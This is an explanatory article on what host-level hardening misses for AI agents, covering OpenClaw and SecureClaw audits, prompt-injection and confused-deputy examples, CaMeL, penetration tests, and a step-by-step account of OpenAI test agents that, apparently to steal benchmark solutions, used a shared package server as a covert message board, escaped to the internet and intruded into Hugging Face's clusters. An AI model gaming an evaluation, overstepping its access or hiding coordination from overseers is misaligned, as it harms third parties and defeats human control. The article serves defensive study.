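# What host-level hardening cannot cover for AI agents: networks, lateral movement, memory and shared machines

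## What an AI agent runs on, and what host-level hardening does

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, credentials and usually a memory, which it uses to work on a task over many steps. The model normally runs on the computers of the company that sells access to it. The rest of the agent is software that receives messages, calls the model, runs commands and keeps files. This software runs on a machine that the operator, the person in charge of the agent, has to look after. Host-level hardening means securing that machine and its software through permissions, patches, secret storage, safe settings and a local sandbox, which limits the files, processes and connections a program can use.

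OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is a popular agent of this kind. People install it on their own laptop or a rented server and talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar apps. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious instructions in OpenClaw's add-on library, reports that OpenClaw has over 141,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and describes users who connect it to workplace chats, financial accounts and social media.

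### The path of one request

Suppose the operator sends OpenClaw a Telegram message: look up the town library's Saturday opening hours, and remember that Saturday is library day.

Telegram passes the message to the gateway, the service that receives messages and runs the agent. The gateway first checks the sender. On most chat channels, a stranger gets a pairing code in reply, and the message goes no further until the operator approves the sender. For an approved sender, the gateway finds the right conversation and assembles what the model will see. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this includes a base prompt, the instructions of any installed skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts), context files from the agent's workspace, and settings for that run. The gateway also includes the conversation so far.

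All of this goes to the model provider as one request. The model cannot open a web page itself, so it returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments. OpenClaw checks the arguments against the tool's expected format before running the tool. OpenClaw then adds the text of the library's page to the context, and the gateway calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces an answer, which the gateway sends back through Telegram and saves in a transcript.

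OpenClaw keeps its memory as plain Markdown text in the workspace. It loads the main memory file at the start of each session, so if a note about Saturdays is saved there today, the model will read it again next week.

| Step | Machine | Account on the host | Credential | Network connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Telegram's servers, then the gateway's host | The gateway's user account | Telegram bot token | Host and Telegram |
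| Gateway | Host | Same | Gateway token or password, for apps that control it | Local port, closed to other machines by default |
| Model call | Provider's servers | Same | Provider's API key or login token | Host to provider |
| Tool call | Host, a sandbox on it, or a paired device | Same, unless a sandbox or device changes it | None for a public page; a calendar or mailbox needs its own | Host to the library's website |
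| Result | Host, provider, Telegram | Same | API key and bot token again | Host to provider and to Telegram |
| Memory write | Host | Same | None beyond the right to write the file | None for the file; search indexing may send text to an outside provider |

The account column barely changes, and I would not expect an operator to notice that from using the thing.

OpenClaw's sandboxing is opt-in, so on a default install the tools run as the same user who owns the bot token, API keys, transcripts and memory files. Its developers advise operators to assume that anything in the state directory may contain secrets. An attacker can also use those secrets to access accounts on other machines, which helps with lateral movement (moving from one compromised system or identity to others).

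### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The library's web page could also contain an instruction for any AI assistant that reads it to add Saturday's bake sale to the reader's calendar. The agent fetched the page for the opening hours, but the model receives the instruction in the same stream of text as the operator's request. The model may then respond with a tool call that adds the bake sale to the operator's calendar.

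Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and its model treats as instructions from its operator. An attacker doesn't need access to the agent's chat channels, because web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry such text. OpenClaw puts markers around outside content labeling it untrusted, which helps somewhat, but its developers still describe the problem as unsolved and instructions in the system prompt as "soft guidance only".

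The bake sale is also an example of a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone else. Whoever wrote the library's page had no access to the calendar, but prompt injection led the agent to use the operator's access on the writer's behalf. This kind of misuse can also occur in ordinary software that has no language model.

OpenClaw has had a more serious flaw of this kind, in a tool that let the agent edit the gateway's own settings. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw as high even though only the owner could reach the tool, because the model "is not a trusted principal". Version 2026.4.23 replaced a list of forbidden changes with an allowlist of permitted ones, so the agent can change only a few settings for prompts, models and mentions.

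OpenClaw's developers apply that reasoning throughout the project. According to its *Security trust model*, they normally close reports that show only prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox. They assume that someone can manipulate the model, and they rely on settings to limit the damage.

### What each item on a hardening checklist prevents

Most of those settings would be familiar to anyone who has run a server. The first is to run the agent as a non-root user, under an ordinary account of its own. Root is the administrator account, which can change anything on the machine. Without root access, a hijacked command cannot replace system programs or read files restricted to other users, but it can still read whatever the agent's account can read.

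File permissions keep other users of the machine from reading or changing the agent's files. OpenClaw recommends that only the agent's user have access to the state directory and the configuration file. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* rates it as critical if others can change stored model credentials, but only as a warning if others can read them. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model*, however, rates the exposure of providers' API keys as critical. The stricter rating seems right, since a copied key works from any machine until somebody revokes it.

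A read-only file system prevents a hijacked process from leaving changes behind, such as an altered program or a rewritten skill. OpenClaw's sandbox can give the agent read-only access to its workspace, or no access. Removing the file-editing tools is weaker, because an agent that can still run shell commands can use them to write files. OpenClaw's audit warns about this combination. A drawback of read-only access is that OpenClaw doesn't automatically save memories before condensing a long conversation.

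Dropping kernel privileges matters most for containers. The kernel is the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files, memory and the network. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel. On Linux, seccomp filters the requests a process can make to the kernel, and AppArmor restricts the files and powers available to a program. Both make it harder for hostile code to escape the container. OpenClaw's audit reports a critical finding if a sandbox profile weakens either one, or if the container shares the host's network or mounts the host's credential folders.

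Secret storage keeps keys out of places that people copy, share or show to the model. Every backup of a configuration file includes any password written in it, and a model can repeat a key from its prompt in a reply. OpenClaw lets operators put a reference to a secret in the configuration and store the secret elsewhere, and it redacts sensitive tool output in logs by default. The operator still has to keep the secret store where the agent's tools can't reach it.

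Patches remove flaws that an attacker could look up and reuse, like the settings flaw above. The software beneath the agent needs patching too, and OpenClaw's audit flags outdated versions of Node, the program that runs OpenClaw's code.

With local-only binding, the gateway accepts connections only from programs on its own machine, so a stranger on the internet cannot reach its control interface directly. An ordinary OpenClaw install starts with this setting, but OpenClaw's *Security* notes that container images expose the gateway by default. An operator who chose a container as a precaution may therefore have made the gateway easier to reach, with a token or password as the main barrier. Binding also does not affect egress, the network traffic leaving an environment.

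Tool approval requires a person to approve the model's request before it is executed, which prevents a hijacked agent from running a command that nobody has seen. OpenClaw turns approval off by default for commands on the host, a mode that OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* labels "YOLO". Its developers defend this default as a deliberate convenience for a trusted operator. Even with approval on, an operator who permanently approves a programming language's interpreter has approved almost anything written in that language, unless a stricter setting requires fresh approval for code supplied inside the command.

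Of these eight items, only an approval step that covered calendar entries would have stopped the bake sale.

### OpenClaw's audit command and the operator it assumes

Operators can check much of this list with one command, `openclaw security audit`. It inspects who can message the agent, which tools those people can reach, how the gateway listens and authenticates, file permissions, sandbox settings, command approval, browser control and plugins. It rates each finding as information, warning or critical. A deeper mode also tries to connect to the gateway and scans the code of plugins and skills. It scans up to 500 source files for each plugin or skill and skips files larger than one mebibyte.

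The command has a repair option that restricts open group chats to an allowlist and tightens file permissions. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* calls it "intentionally narrow". The documentation for OpenSkyNet, a derivative of OpenClaw with the same command, lists what the option does not change, including passwords and keys, dangerous tools and network exposure. In OpenClaw's catalogue of findings, all 15 entries marked as automatically fixable concern file permissions. The developers rank file permissions fourth in urgency, after open access to an agent with tools, public exposure of the gateway and remote control of the browser. An operator who only runs the repair may therefore leave more urgent problems unfixed.

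The audit also checks a deployment against OpenClaw's assumption that each gateway serves "a single operator or a mutually trusting team". Older guidance described a personal assistant with a single trusted operator. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a line across which one party does not trust another's code, data or requests by default. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority to use those tools. Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator.

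A clean audit result applies to a gateway used by one person or by colleagues who trust each other, not to one shared by several tenants (users, customers or agents whose data and authority must stay apart). The developers prescribe separate gateways for people who do not trust each other. The audit warns if a configuration appears to serve several users, but the developers describe this check as a heuristic.

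### SecureClaw's 55 checks

SecureClaw, a free, open-source add-on from the security company Adversa AI, builds on this base. According to Help Net Security's *SecureClaw*, it combines a plugin, which runs as code, with a skill, which adds written rules to what the model reads. Adversa AI's co-founder, Alex Polyakov, argues in the article that security tools consisting only of a skill have a basic weakness, because an injected instruction can tell the model to ignore them. His argument is good, and it applies equally to SecureClaw's own 15 behavioural rules.

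The 55 automated checks cover much of the same ground as OpenClaw's audit. Adversa AI's launch announcement cited "over 51" checks and named misconfigurations, exposed gateway ports and weak file permissions as problems they look for. Adversa AI's *SecureClaw 2.1.0* brought the total to 55 by adding four checks, including one for injected instructions in the files that define the agent's identity and one on an emergency stop. The skill has its own smaller audit, with more than 25 checks on software versions, authentication, sandboxing, approval settings, installed skills, privacy rules and spending limits.

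Adversa AI's product page, *SecureClaw*, goes well beyond that inventory. It claims coverage of "every known OpenClaw incident" and of all ten threat categories in a list for AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks. Matching a control to a category shows that the control exists, but not how often it stops an attack. The page promises notice of tampered identity files "within minutes", but the check runs every 12 hours. It also says that OpenClaw doesn't scan add-on code, but OpenClaw's deep audit now does. The company is more careful about prompt injection, which it says no product can fully solve.

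Operators who install SecureClaw must also trust it with the files it inspects. According to ClawHub, the catalogue of OpenClaw skills, SecureClaw's scripts read the main configuration and other files that may hold credentials. OpenClaw's *Security audit*, a review on its skill hub, finds the skill mostly suited to its purpose. It advises operators to read the installer before running it, because the installer writes standing instructions into the agent's files and some of those instructions may remain after removal.

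## Why a hardened host does not make a secure system

OpenClaw's audit and SecureClaw's 55 checks look mostly at the files, settings, accounts and ports of one machine. It is tempting to read a clean result as a sign that the agent is safe to leave running. The case against doing so has three premises:

1. A host check reads the state of one machine.
2. The harm a compromised agent can do also depends on what it can reach over the network, what its credentials open elsewhere, what it has stored and who shares its infrastructure.
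3. All of these can vary while the machine's state stays the same.

So a machine can pass every check while the system around it stays exposed.

Credentials illustrate the third premise most clearly. Suppose two bookkeepers run identical agents on identical laptops. Each laptop stores a token for an accounting service in a file that only the agent's account can read. Both tokens allow the agent to view invoices, but the second also allows it to change suppliers' bank details. An audit of the laptops would not show this difference, because the accounting service records each token's permissions on its own servers. An attacker who compromises either agent can leak invoices, but only the second agent's token would also let them redirect payments. The two agents therefore differ in blast radius, which is everything an attacker can read, change or stop after compromising one component. *SoK* (Dehghantanha,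 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists over-broad tokens as a typical precondition for attacks through cloud services, with lateral movement as one result.

This only shows that a gap is possible. How large it is depends on the deployment.

### One document and a clean audit

For example, a housing charity might use an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent reads the invoices from a shared folder, enters them in the accounting service and emails queries to suppliers. It has a persistent memory like OpenClaw's and runs in a container on an office server, next to a colleague's agent.

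The server passes every item on the hardening checklist, including human approval for shell commands. The charity doesn't require approval for emails or accounting entries, because the agent produces dozens of them a day.

An attacker now sends the charity an invoice containing hidden instructions, and the model follows them. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) also assumes that the attacker controls the agent ("we grant the attacker the agent") when designing defenses for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

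The hardening still protects the server itself, but quite a lot remains open to the attacker:

| What the attacker can attempt | Permission that makes it legitimate on the host |
|---|---|
| Email other suppliers' invoices to an outsider | The agent may use the mailbox |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The agent may use the accounting token |
| Upload documents to an unfamiliar website | The agent may open outgoing connections |
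| Connect to the office file server | The agent may open connections, and the file server trusts the office network |
| Save a false note about where to send payments | The agent may write to its own memory |
| Mislead the colleague's agent | The agent may write to a folder that both agents read |
| Give the bookkeeper a false summary | The agent may answer its operator |

None of these breaks a rule on the server. Its logs would show an authorized account using authorized tools.

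Better infrastructure would stop some of them, but probably not the false summary. Podala Narasimha lists misleading summaries among the risks that remain even with his full set of controls, and relies on human reviewers to catch them. He also notes that the agent must be able to reach its model provider, so any sensitive text in its context leaves the network by design.

### Better models and CaMeL

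The charity's troubles began when the model followed the instructions in the invoice. A better model might ignore them, and models have improved at this. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks carried over from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

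A low success rate per attempt offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could see the full conversation, which real attackers often can't. Still, if attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries.

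Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, a swarm of AI agents that propose injections, test them and share notes. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the injected text asks for a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, the agent books a tutoring session and the injected text tells it to log a health reading. Because the requests are harmless, the scenarios test whether a model obeys text in a tool's output, separately from whether it recognizes danger.

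Kurakin and colleagues found that a capable swarm could reliably trick even models that had seemed robust, and that every target's resistance fell significantly as the attacker improved. A finished product would probably do better than these tests suggest, because they switched off Gemini's protections outside the model and because a model might refuse a harmful request where it accepts a harmless one.

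General capability doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, found that capability alone did not make a model robust. The competition's organizers also found that model family and training mattered more than capability.

A more ambitious response is to design the agent so that a fooled model can do little harm. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed such a design, CaMeL, in 2025. It separates control flow (which actions the agent takes, and in what order) from data flow (the values passed between them). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model reads only the operator's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents and extracts values from them. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks each tool call against security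 policies before making it.

Suppose the charity's operator asks a CaMeL agent to pay an invoice. The program reads the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A hidden instruction to email other invoices fails because the program has no email step. But the attacker also wrote the account number, so the program pays the account the attacker chose. To stop that payment, somebody has to write a policy, such as one that accepts account numbers only from the charity's supplier register.

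In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

All the remaining successful attacks happened at handovers, where one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another. In a separate demonstration, the researchers hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent passed it on in a summary, and a notification agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though every agent was running CaMeL. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent untrusted data between agents through a separate channel, no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

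Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

Some tasks also don't suit a design that requires the agent to plan every step in advance, because the steps are in the untrusted document. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The adapted version kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance, and an attacker could still use a fake button to steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that CaMeL gives no sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. Sophos, a security vendor, claims in an undated article, *Inside the lethal trifecta*, that no mainstream agent software has adopted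 such a design.

CaMeL seems a much better defense against prompt injection than relying on the model to detect it. But it changes the agent's design rather than the host, so its success would support the argument that hardening the host isn't enough to secure the system. It also treats the operator's request as trusted, so it doesn't help when the attacker is an approved user.

### IBM's penetration tests

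In a penetration test, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025. Both targets were proprietary agent products, which might be expected to have fewer flaws than open-source agents because of stricter coding standards and reviews.

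One product was an assistant for fixing bugs on GitHub. When a repository's owner tags a bug report, the assistant reads it, copies the repository and proposes a fix. The testers had the source code and attacked a copy of the assistant in an isolated cloud environment. They found that someone who could only file bug reports could influence the proposed fix with a false error message, because the assistant often gave the report more weight than the code. That person could also hide instructions in the report that the assistant would read but a human reviewer would not see on the page.

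The assistant could run only allowlisted commands, but some of them had little-known features that could run other programs. The testers used these features to run their own code on the hosting platform and connect out to a server they controlled. They could then reach internal cloud storage containing copies of other customers' repositories.

The other product let users build and publish their own agents. It ran their code in a container with few limits on requests to the kernel and none on outgoing connections. The model identified one piece of code as potentially unsafe but still ran it. Users could also bypass the model and run code through a debugging page. Inside the container, the testers found certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files remained between sessions, so one user could find another's data.

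Eykholt and colleagues give no counts or success rates, and two unnamed products can't represent a whole industry. The developers' explanations may be the most useful part of the paper. The GitHub assistant's team said that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The team also relied on the cloud platform's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

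Many good checklists already include egress rules and network segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and allowing only stated connections between them. Eykholt and colleagues also recommend strict egress filtering. But the GitHub assistant already had an allowlist, human approval and monitoring, all of which would have met a checklist's requirements.

Verifying a control requires attempting the forbidden action from where the agent runs and seeing it fail. Listing the control shows only that somebody thought of it, and reading its configuration shows only that a rule exists. The rules can also be hard to interpret: Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found permission rules at several levels, with a complex order of precedence. An operator can write a policy that passes an audit but doesn't do what they intended.

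A checklist that required live tests of the network and of each credential would answer most of this criticism, but those tests would go beyond checking the host.

### Four agents tested like operating systems

An operating system is supposed to stay secure even if a user runs something foolish. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent software should likewise treat its model as an untrusted user whose actions need outside limits.

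The researchers tested OpenClaw and three similar agents: IronClaw, built with security as a priority; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. They mostly kept the recommended default settings, but enabled Nanobot's optional sandbox. They ran each agent in its own virtual machine, reset the machine before every test, and recorded what the agent did with a monitor in the kernel.

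The researchers tried 16 attacks, using either a malicious skill or messages from someone allowed to talk to the agent. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot, though some attacks did not apply to the last two.

Sandboxing made a large difference. On the three agents that used it, only two of 15 attempts to get at protected files, settings and secrets worked. But on the same three agents, 11 of the 13 applicable attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory worked. On all four agents, one user could extract another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent message a third person.

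OpenClaw's developers would object that these users shouldn't have shared a gateway. Pirch and colleagues also tested version 2026.4.15, which came out before the fix to OpenClaw's settings tool. Their criticism of OpenClaw's audit is harder to answer, because the code scanner recognized one way of writing a dangerous function call but missed equivalent ones, so a skill's author could easily evade it.

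The results varied with the model. The main tests used Qwen3.5-122b, an open-weight model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, including the theft of another user's data, though the team made little effort to adapt the attacks. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 revealed only a redacted version of the secret, but the other six attacks still worked.

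The main findings of both studies divide roughly as follows:

| Finding | Source | Would a host-level fix have closed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed commands could run other programs | Eykholt and colleagues | Yes, with a safer tool and a strict sandbox |
| Containers held certificates and internal addresses | Eykholt and colleagues | Yes, with a clean container image |
| One user's files remained for the next | Eykholt and colleagues | Yes, by deleting storage after each session |
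| An attacker could rewrite OpenClaw's code or take its stored credentials | Pirch and colleagues | Yes; both attacks failed on the three sandboxed agents |
| Containers could connect to an attacker's server | Eykholt and colleagues | Partly; a local sandbox can block connections, but the agent needs some of them |
| The GitHub assistant could reach other customers' code | Eykholt and colleagues | No; the cloud storage has to refuse the request |
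| False bug reports influenced proposed fixes | Eykholt and colleagues | No; reading bug reports is the assistant's job |
| Monitoring ignored a trusted internal service | Eykholt and colleagues | No; the monitoring belonged to the wider platform |
| One user could take another's data | Pirch and colleagues | No; the agent's account can read both users' sessions |
| An attacker could have the agent message a third person | Pirch and colleagues | No; sending messages is part of the agent's job |

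### Whether hosts should come first

Four of these ten findings come down to basic host security, so it might make sense to fix hosts before anything else. Other evidence also supports this view: Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical, and Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 agent frameworks. Most losses may well come from missed basics, but we can't tell from counts of flaws, which don't measure how often attackers used them or what the damage cost.

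This is mostly right as advice about what to do first. An operator with an unpatched gateway open to the internet should fix that before worrying about false memories. But more work is needed after that, since the three sandboxed agents still failed most of the tests of separation between users, skills and memory. Some of that work can also start before the server is secure. If the charity's agent only needs to read invoices from the accounting service, the bookkeeper can replace its token with a read-only one today.

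## The July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI's test environment into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed accounts, so we can use the case to test the argument that hardening a host isn't enough to secure a system. If the argument is right, the agents should have escaped through something they had permission to use, rather than mainly by breaking the container or machine they ran in.

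The intruders were the AI agents themselves, and nobody had hijacked them with a prompt injection. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents find and exploit flaws in software, and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat by stealing the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI gives the same explanation.

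### A container with one way out

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes an environment that already went beyond host-level hardening. Each run had its own container, with tools such as a shell, a browser and Python. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, so an agent that took over its container would not automatically gain internet access. Internet access rules varied by workload. Some runs were meant to have no access, while others could read web pages through WebCache, a service that fetched them under central rules.

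Agents working on software also need packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. To keep containers from contacting public package sites directly, OpenAI ran its own package server using JFrog's Artifactory. When a container requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from outside and kept a copy. Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which let them write files as well as read them.

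Artifactory therefore had an outside connection that the containers lacked, and all of these workloads could send it requests. Someone who inspected only a container would have found no direct route to the internet and missed the indirect route through Artifactory.

### Notes on the package server

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get Artifactory to fetch the files. This is server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to make a request that the attacker cannot make directly. It is another case of the confused deputy. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the server.

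Four days later, an agent in another run needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents started finding such notes the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The agents didn't need a software flaw to do this, because their shared credential already let them write files that others could read. The containers kept the runs' processes apart but didn't stop the agents from communicating through a server they could all write to.

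By May 26, agents had made the request forgery work, partly with information from the board, and had reached the internet. On the same day, agents with permitted access through WebCache found six Hugging Face user tokens that people had exposed online. They used them to create a repository and a small web relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode is connected to the July intrusion, but it shows that agents could change things on other sites through WebCache.

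On June 26, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They created their own administrator accounts and installed add-ons that ran their commands on the server. They also kept using the board to share commands, results and credentials. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on June 27 but let the evaluation continue.

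The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on July 4. OpenAI's staff then discovered the compromise and took the server offline. They started a rebuilt server on July 6, after removing the shared credential from new workloads, blocking the vulnerable functions and limiting the kinds of requests agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed.

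These repairs were sensible, but the containers could still reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could still reach the internet. Anyone who found another flaw in Artifactory could use it to reach the internet the same way.

### Out to the internet

Agents found one quickly. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and just after midnight UTC on July 8 an agent reached a public bug-tracking site, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. Later that day, agents started a new message board, this time writing their messages as folder names. They developed rules for addressing messages, sharing tools and resolving conflicts between agents. Willison (2026) counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes of a later version of Artifactory.

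On July 9, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The second agent then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out through Artifactory instead.

This is the clearest evidence in the case that host-level hardening has limits. The network rule held even after the agent had taken over the machine, but there was a way around it through Artifactory. Other agents had already reached the internet on July 8, before the first root access to a virtual machine in OpenAI's account, so a stronger sandbox would probably not have contained them.

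OpenAI's earlier public statements described the intrusion somewhat differently. According to SOC Prime's summary in *Hugging Face Breach*, the models moved between machines until they reached one with open internet access. In the August report, Artifactory itself relayed requests to the outside. Both accounts start with the package server, so the difference doesn't matter much here.

Agents could also use Artifactory to attack other workloads. From July 9, one agent exploited a flaw in how the server stored container images, the files from which containers start. The agent got Artifactory to save an image it controlled under the name of a trusted one. Any workload that requested the trusted image could then have run the agent's code. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that a workload had used the agent's image.

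Once outside, the agents found an application for CyberGym, another security benchmark, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login. They exploited it and gained root access inside that customer's container. They did not breach Modal's isolation or the platform itself, but the container had internet access, which was enough for them to use it as a base.

They also used leaked credentials to get into an account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and kept data and tools there. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, all with write access, and posted them to the message board.

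### From one worker to several clusters

The container at Modal had no direct network path to Hugging Face's internal systems. But Hugging Face accepts datasets from users, and programs called workers open them on its production servers. A malicious dataset could therefore reach a worker as ordinary input, much as the malicious invoice reached the charity's agent.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The disclosure identified dataset processing as the point of entry. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

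The first flaw let a dataset make a worker disclose files from its own machine. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company, Hugging Face checked the web addresses from which datasets loaded data against an allowlist, but did not check paths to local files. Early on July 11, a worker returned its settings, which included production credentials. Agents posted those credentials to the message board within half an hour.

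The second flaw was a template injection, in which software treats part of a data file as code and runs it. It gave an agent control of a worker at 16:07 UTC that day, and agents went on to run code on 41 workers. The compromised workers got their instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploaded their results there. Because this traffic went to the company's own site, a filter looking for connections to suspicious sites would probably have missed it.

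The credentials an agent found determined what it could do next. One agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained temporary credentials for the machine that a worker ran on, which let it read information about that machine and the worker's container. When it tried to list more of the Kubernetes cluster (the group of machines that Kubernetes manages) or read the cluster's stored secrets, the cluster denied the requests.

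Other agents got further with other credentials. One used a worker's access to enter a more privileged program and gain root on a production machine. It then obtained the secret for a connector, part of a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and used it to list about 54 destinations. noze attributes the connector's privileges to a provisioning error that put its account in a group with full administrator rights. OpenAI describes the access gained at this point as administrator-equivalent but read-only. Early the next morning, agents created containers in two connected clusters, so by then they could make changes.

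OpenAI puts the time from code running in a single worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters at under 13 hours.

Hugging Face had also restricted network access to its private code repositories. On the evening of July 11, agents found a key to the company's virtual private network (VPN) among a cluster's stored secrets. The VPN lets approved machines connect as if they were inside the company. About a day later, the agents used the key to enroll the container at Modal as an approved machine. Less than two hours after that, they were downloading code, and they took four private repositories in all.

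The agents also used a draft change to trigger an automated test in one code repository, but nobody merged the draft into a release. According to noze, the intrusion ended on July 13 after Hugging Face's security team cut network access.

### What failed and what held at each stage

| Stage | Control in place | Why it failed | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange notes, from May 12 | A separate container for each run | The runs shared a server and a credential that could write to it | No control that OpenAI reports |
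| Agents reach the internet, May 26 and July 8–9 | No direct outside connections for most workloads | Artifactory could connect out, and agents exploited flaws in it | The direct connection from the sandbox stayed blocked |
| Agents enter a Hugging Face worker, July 11 | An allowlist of addresses for loading data | It did not cover local files, and a second flaw let a dataset run code | The base at Modal had no direct path to the cluster |
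| Agents take over clusters, July 11–12 | Limited credentials for each machine | Other credentials on the same systems had much broader rights | The limited credentials did not open the cluster's secrets |
| Agents download code, July 13 | Network restrictions on code repositories | A cluster stored a key to the VPN | No altered code reached a release |
| Agents try to reach databases, July 11–13 | A password on one database; private links and an allowlist on another | A worker's settings contained the password | The private links and allowlist, according to SOC Prime |

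Published accounts differ on the last row. OpenAI first announced that its models had breached Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime, summarizing the July 27 timeline, reports that the agents never reached the main production database. Their attempts failed because it accepted connections only over private links and from network addresses on an allowlist.

The agents opened a separate internal database belonging to the dataset service. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* calls this the only database breached and attributes the breach to a password that never expired. An agent used the password six minutes after gaining root on the machine. Hugging Face found no changes to the database and no sign of bulk copying.

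SOC Prime's claim about the database allowlist deserves some caution, because SOC Prime is a security vendor writing second-hand and noze's summary of the same timeline doesn't mention the allowlist. The claim fits OpenAI's August report, which lists production database credentials among what the agents took but doesn't report that the agents used them on the main database.

If SOC Prime is right, the code repositories and the production database both had network restrictions, but the database's were stricter. The VPN protecting the repositories accepted any machine with a valid key, and the agents found one. The database also checked where the connection came from, so a stolen password wasn't enough. The allowlist might still have failed later, since agents with control of enough clusters could perhaps have found a machine at a permitted address. They began mapping the database's servers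 on the morning of July 12 and lost access the next day, so the allowlist only had to hold for about a day and a half.

The main customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and CyberGym. This is little for an intruder with administrator access to several clusters, partly because of the controls and partly because the agents were looking for particular answers. An intruder intent on stealing data might have taken much more with the same access.

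### How far the case applies to other agents

OpenAI's agents were unusual in several ways. The model behind most of the intrusion was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its products allow. Many of their tasks may have been impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

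OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment when the expected tools didn't work. In its later experiments, using the software and system prompt from its products could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, on a test it designed after the incident. Still, they are a good reason not to expect an ordinary office agent to break into package servers.

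The weaknesses the agents used are much less unusual. People had published working tokens in a dataset, a connector had rights it didn't need, and a cluster stored a key to the VPN. A human attacker or an agent controlled by a prompt injection could have used all of these. Hugging Face also could not control whether OpenAI left its safeguards on.

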